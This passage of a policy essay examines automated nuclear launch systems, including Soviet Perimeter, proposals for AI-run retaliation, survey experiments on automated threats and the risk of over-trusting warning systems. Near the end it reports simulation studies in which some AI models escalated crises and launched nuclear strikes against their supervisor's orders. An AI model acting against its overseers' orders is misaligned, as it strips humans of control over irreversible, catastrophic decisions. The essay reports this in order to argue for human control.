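They were less committed to the idea than their title suggests. They listed three alternatives, each with drawbacks: forces that could better survive a first strike, such as mobile missiles; a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent; and American missiles stationed close enough to put Russia and China under the same time pressure. They accepted that AI often fails, and that a machine cannot learn nuclear war through practice, the way a computer learned the board game Go. They wrote that the country's choice of option was not their main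 concern.

Andropov had cited the same six-minute figure in arguing against the Pershing II in 1983. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers only about 540 kilometres in six minutes, so it would have to be launched from a submarine, ship or aircraft fairly close to the American coast.

O'Brien (2019) replied the next month in *Whither Skynet?*, arguing that the new Russian weapons had hardly changed the threat to American leaders. A hypersonic glide vehicle, which rides up on a ballistic missile and then glides to its target, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary warhead, so it would give the president more warning, though less idea of where it would land. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo could destroy a port but could not reach Offutt Air Force Base, far inland in Nebraska. O'Brien did not directly address the hypersonic cruise missiles behind the six-minute figure,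 but he pointed out that submarine-launched cruise missiles had threatened Washington for decades.

O'Brien also objected that a machine would have to work with bad data, whereas a Go player can see every piece on the board. A country planning an attack has every reason to feed false information to American sensors beforehand, and once fighting starts it may well hit the satellites and networks that carry accurate information. He doubted that a computer would cope with this any better than a person. Computers have become far more capable since 2019, but they still couldn't receive data over links that an enemy had cut.

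O'Brien did want AI to sort intelligence. In 1962 the United States photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect this evidence until January 1963, after the missile crisis. If a system had connected it in time, American leaders, who were planning to bomb and invade the island, would have known that nuclear warheads might already be there. O'Brien preferred to rely on mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, or letters like those kept on British submarines to survive an attack.

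Tom Nichols of the US Naval War College also attacked the proposal, largely because a launch system without people might start a nuclear war by accident, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019).

The critics have the stronger argument. If six minutes is too short for a president to decide, it is safer to make the decision less urgent, with forces and commanders that can survive the first strike. A machine that launches within six minutes would take the decision away from a person without removing the deadline. Lowther and McGiffin borrowed Perimeter's nickname for a system that would make it unnecessary to wait for nuclear explosions before firing, although Perimeter was supposed to let Soviet leaders wait for them.

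### A government that held back

Perimeter also supports the more reassuring argument that most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use. The Soviet Union had as strong a reason to automate retaliation as any country is likely to have. Its engineers had designed an automatic trigger, but by most accounts its leaders left the last decision to a duty crew. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reaches the same conclusion, arguing that computers fail and politicians dislike giving up control of important decisions.

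A single case is weak evidence for these arguments. The Soviet refusal of an automatic trigger apparently came from a few senior officers who considered it in peacetime, and another marshal with different advisers might have accepted it. If Khalin is right that the modernised Russian system has an automatic mode, a leader could now decide during a crisis whether to turn it on.

The researcher Jacquelyn Schneider has watched people make that choice in a crisis game. Some players who feared losing command of their forces gave launch authority to officers at the missile sites. But in many games, players wanted to automate the launch completely and let algorithms decide when to retaliate, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. Schneider found this the most unsettling result. The players did not usually explain how the automation would work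 or whether anyone could build it in time, so the game is better evidence of an impulse to automate than of what a government would do. But a real crisis would also be short and stressful, and Akhromeev was under no such pressure when he rejected the automatic trigger.

### Commitments that nobody can take back

Perimeter also appears in warnings about AI systems that make commitments on people's behalf. A government can make a threat more believable by giving up its power to back out, for example by having a machine carry out the threat automatically. The danger is that nobody can stop the machine if it makes a mistake or the government changes its mind. The argument treats Perimeter as an automatic system with little chance of an override once triggered.

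That description fits the original plan much better than the system the Soviets built. The Soviet authorities rejected the original plan partly because they feared that nobody could stop it, and by most accounts the crew of the system they built could still decline to launch. Perimeter was also not much of a commitment towards Washington, since Moscow kept it secret.

Some of it was still hard to undo. A leader who had sent the preliminary command and then lost his communications could not withdraw it, and the missiles in their silos would have launched on a command missile's signal whatever their own crews thought. Horowitz and colleagues give a clearer example from after the Cold War. Russia stopped aiming its missiles at the United States in peacetime, but reportedly programmed them to return to their wartime targets if they were launched without a flight plan. An accidental launch would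 then have hit the United States automatically.

An override may also do little good if its operators trust the machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft after the system's automated radar misidentified them. The crews had the final decision to fire, but Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". The warning about commitments is therefore sound, but the rejected Soviet plan and the Patriot shootdowns are better evidence for it than Perimeter is.

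### Nuclear blackmail by machine

Perimeter was designed for retaliation, but in *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked whether a government could use the same kind of automation to get its way in a crisis it had started. In their summary, they write that Moscow deployed an automated launch system. This oversimplifies the Soviet system, which passed launch authority to an official in a bunker, as their main text correctly explains. Their experiments do not depend on the simplified description.

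They presented British people with an invented crisis set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In the vaguest version, he does not mention nuclear weapons. In the second, he threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries, and keeps the launch decision for himself. In the third, he makes the same threat but announces that Russian AI will launch automatically when early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order and, in the third version, that the AI system is on.

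The first survey, in September 2023, covered 800 members of the public. All of them read the vague warning, then half read the automated nuclear threat and half read the one under Putin's control. Those who read the automated threat put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon, if NATO ignored the warning, 12.3 percentage points higher than the other group did. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed ignoring the warning, against 10.9 per cent in the other group. They also rated an accidental Russian launch over 13 points more likely. Automation made no significant difference to how threatening respondents found Russia, or to their support for military spending or nuclear disarmament.

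A second survey, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out the sentences saying whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable. They were also a little more willing to back down in response to it, but this difference was too small to rule out chance.

In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) read all three versions, with the two nuclear threats in random order.

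| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, human control | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO ignores the warning | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Willingness to back down, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental Russian launch | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support military action after the automated threat than after the one under human control, a difference of ten or eleven people out of 117. But they did not find the automated threat more believable or significantly more likely to cause an accident. Mentioning nuclear weapons at all raised their estimate of the likelihood of nuclear use by about four points, and automation added less than one point.

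This fits poorly with the theory that people back down because they believe the threat. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the published version of the study, suggests two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when predicting a machine that nobody could bargain with, and so chose the safer course. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down.

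Chance is a third possible explanation for the nine-point difference. The published article gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in fifty if automation had no effect. But the MPs answered three questions, and three independent tests would have about a 6 per cent chance of producing at least one such result if automation affected none of the answers. The finding about the public's belief in the automated threat is firmer because it appeared in two separate samples.

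Schwartz and Horowitz themselves now call the effects "meaningful but modest". They also raise the problem of bluffing, and their own numbers make it look serious. Suppose that NATO would back down 55 per cent of the time after an ordinary nuclear threat, and that automation raises this by the MPs' nine points, to 64 per cent. If NATO ignores the warning, Putin fires 39 per cent of the time, roughly as the MPs estimated, but the machine always fires. Let G be what Russia gains if NATO backs down, and C what a nuclear exchange would cost Russia. The three options are then worth:

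| | Value to Russia |
|---|---|
| Putin decides | 0.55G − 0.18C |
| The machine decides | 0.64G − 0.36C |
| Putin announces the machine but leaves it off | 0.64G − 0.14C |

A real machine beats an ordinary threat only if Estonia (G) is worth about twice as much to Russia as avoiding a nuclear exchange (C), even before counting accidents. Bluffing about the machine is better than either, provided that NATO believes it. A sensible leader would therefore bluff, and a sensible opponent would expect a bluff. In the surveys' scenario, British and American intelligence confirmed that the machine was on, which removed this doubt.

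A real government would struggle to provide such proof, because software is hard to demonstrate and no government would show its enemies the code. Horowitz and colleagues explain the problem with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A government that can't prove it has an automated launch system is like a driver who has torn out the wheel but can't open the window, so the other driver doesn't know that he can no longer swerve.

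### Mistakes before the order reaches the bunker

Podvig warns about automation at earlier steps, where people may simply approve what machines show them. In both Russia and the United States, these steps include the assessment of warning data. In Russia, they also include the decision to send the preliminary command.

A wrongful launch from the bunker requires the preliminary command, a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the General Staff, while frightened leaders may launch wrongly just because they believe a false reading from the warning system. That system also affects their other decisions, including whether to switch Perimeter on.

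More accurate warning could make this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the present system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely reporting a massive attack during a crisis, and that leaders who know its faults would reject 99 in 100 such alarms. The chance that they act on a false alarm is 1 in 100,000. An AI system then cuts the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 10,000, but the leaders come to trust it because of its good record and reject only half of its false alarms. The chance that they act on one rises to 1 in 20,000, five times what it was.

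The harm from a false alarm depends on how leaders respond. If they send the preliminary command and wait for explosions, as Podvig believes Soviet leaders would have done, they can still discover the mistake before launching. His argument is therefore more worrying for a country that may launch on warning, before anything has landed, as Russia's 2020 doctrine allows, than for the Soviet Union he describes.

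VRYAN, a Soviet computer program, resembles today's AI decision aids more closely than Perimeter does. The KGB developed it to compare Soviet and American strength so that Soviet leaders would know when they would need to strike first. Its name was a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". According to Horowitz and colleagues, intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched the leadership's belief in an American plan to attack, and the program used it to produce an assessment that confirmed the belief. Many Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more inclined to trust a number. VRYAN did not launch weapons, but it contributed to the war scare of 1983.

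Horowitz and colleagues suggest a modest improvement to warning displays, which would report what the sensors detected and leave the interpretation to the officer. Petrov's screen showed the words "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellites had detected only a flash of light.

### What governments have promised

At their last meeting, in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the understanding as informal and recommend a binding agreement among more nuclear powers, backed by domestic law in each country. In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to require human oversight of nuclear launch decisions.

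According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to human control, and Russia has not. This does not show that Russia has automated anything. But Russia is the only one of the five known to have built a system like Perimeter, so a Russian commitment would matter more than the other four.

The existing promises, usually to keep a human "in the loop", also cover less than they seem to. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes a growing international consensus behind this principle but calls it insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold one another to account. The association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* explains that in practice the phrase has covered people who check the information from warning and command systems as well as those who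 decide on a launch, so a promise about the final decision alone would leave the checking to machines.

Perimeter would pass such a test, because a duty crew that turned the key whenever a light came on would count as human control of the final decision. Lowther and McGiffin's system might pass too, if a government argued that the president had made the decision by approving the responses beforehand.

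### Fixed rules and learned judgement

All these arguments treat a machine from the 1980s as a guide to AI, but Perimeter's equipment followed fixed rules about whether nuclear weapons had exploded and whether a communications line was dead. An engineer could list the events that would satisfy those rules, including accidental ones. An AI system that judges whether an attack is coming has to interpret incomplete evidence about another government's intentions, and nobody can list every way it might go wrong.

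A learning system would also have few data to learn from, because no nuclear-armed country has ever suffered a nuclear attack and so there are no real examples of the signs that come before one. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that such a system could at best flag something as unusual. An enemy could also deceive it more easily than Perimeter. Fooling Perimeter's sensors would have required a real flash, shock and burst of radiation, while a neural network may misread data that an enemy has altered slightly. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre wrote on the defence website War on the Rocks in 2024 that AI also often lacks the context Petrov used to recognise a false alarm.

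Today's language models can draw on far more context than the systems these writers had in mind, and they can explain their conclusions. This could help an officer, for example by giving him a reason to wait when a model reports that radar data are missing. But a language model can also answer an officer's doubts even when its conclusion is wrong, which a red light on a panel could not do. The duty crew could improve on the equipment only if they had information that it lacked. If one AI system interprets the satellite data, radar data and intelligence reports and summarises them for everybody, its overseers have very little left to check it against. The old safeguard of waiting for two different sensors to agree is also much less useful when the same model interprets both.

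Podvig's argument is therefore stronger for AI than it was for Perimeter. The prediction that vulnerable governments will want to automate also applies to AI, because it depends on what leaders fear and hardly at all on how the machine works. The reassuring argument applies less well. Soviet officers rejected one particular trigger, whose failures they could imagine, when somebody formally proposed it. AI could take over the assessment of an attack in small steps, each an improvement on the last, without anybody asking a senior commander to approve the whole system.

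Language models also complicate the idea of automation as a binding commitment. Schwartz and Horowitz reason that a computer won't take the consequences of firing into account unless somebody programs it to. That is true of a circuit but less certain of a language model, which may not do what its government announced. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews two sets of simulated crises. In one, all five models tested escalated the conflict, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. In the other, which tested twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Even the newer models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. But a government would struggle to convince an enemy that a machine will act as announced if it might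 fire without orders or fail to fire when its conditions are met.

Checking a promise of human control would be harder than checking most nuclear agreements. Under the 1987 treaty that abolished medium-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Both types had also carried Perimeter's radio transmitters. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the missiles apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Inspectors have no comparable instrument to determine whether an officer or a program will give the launch order.
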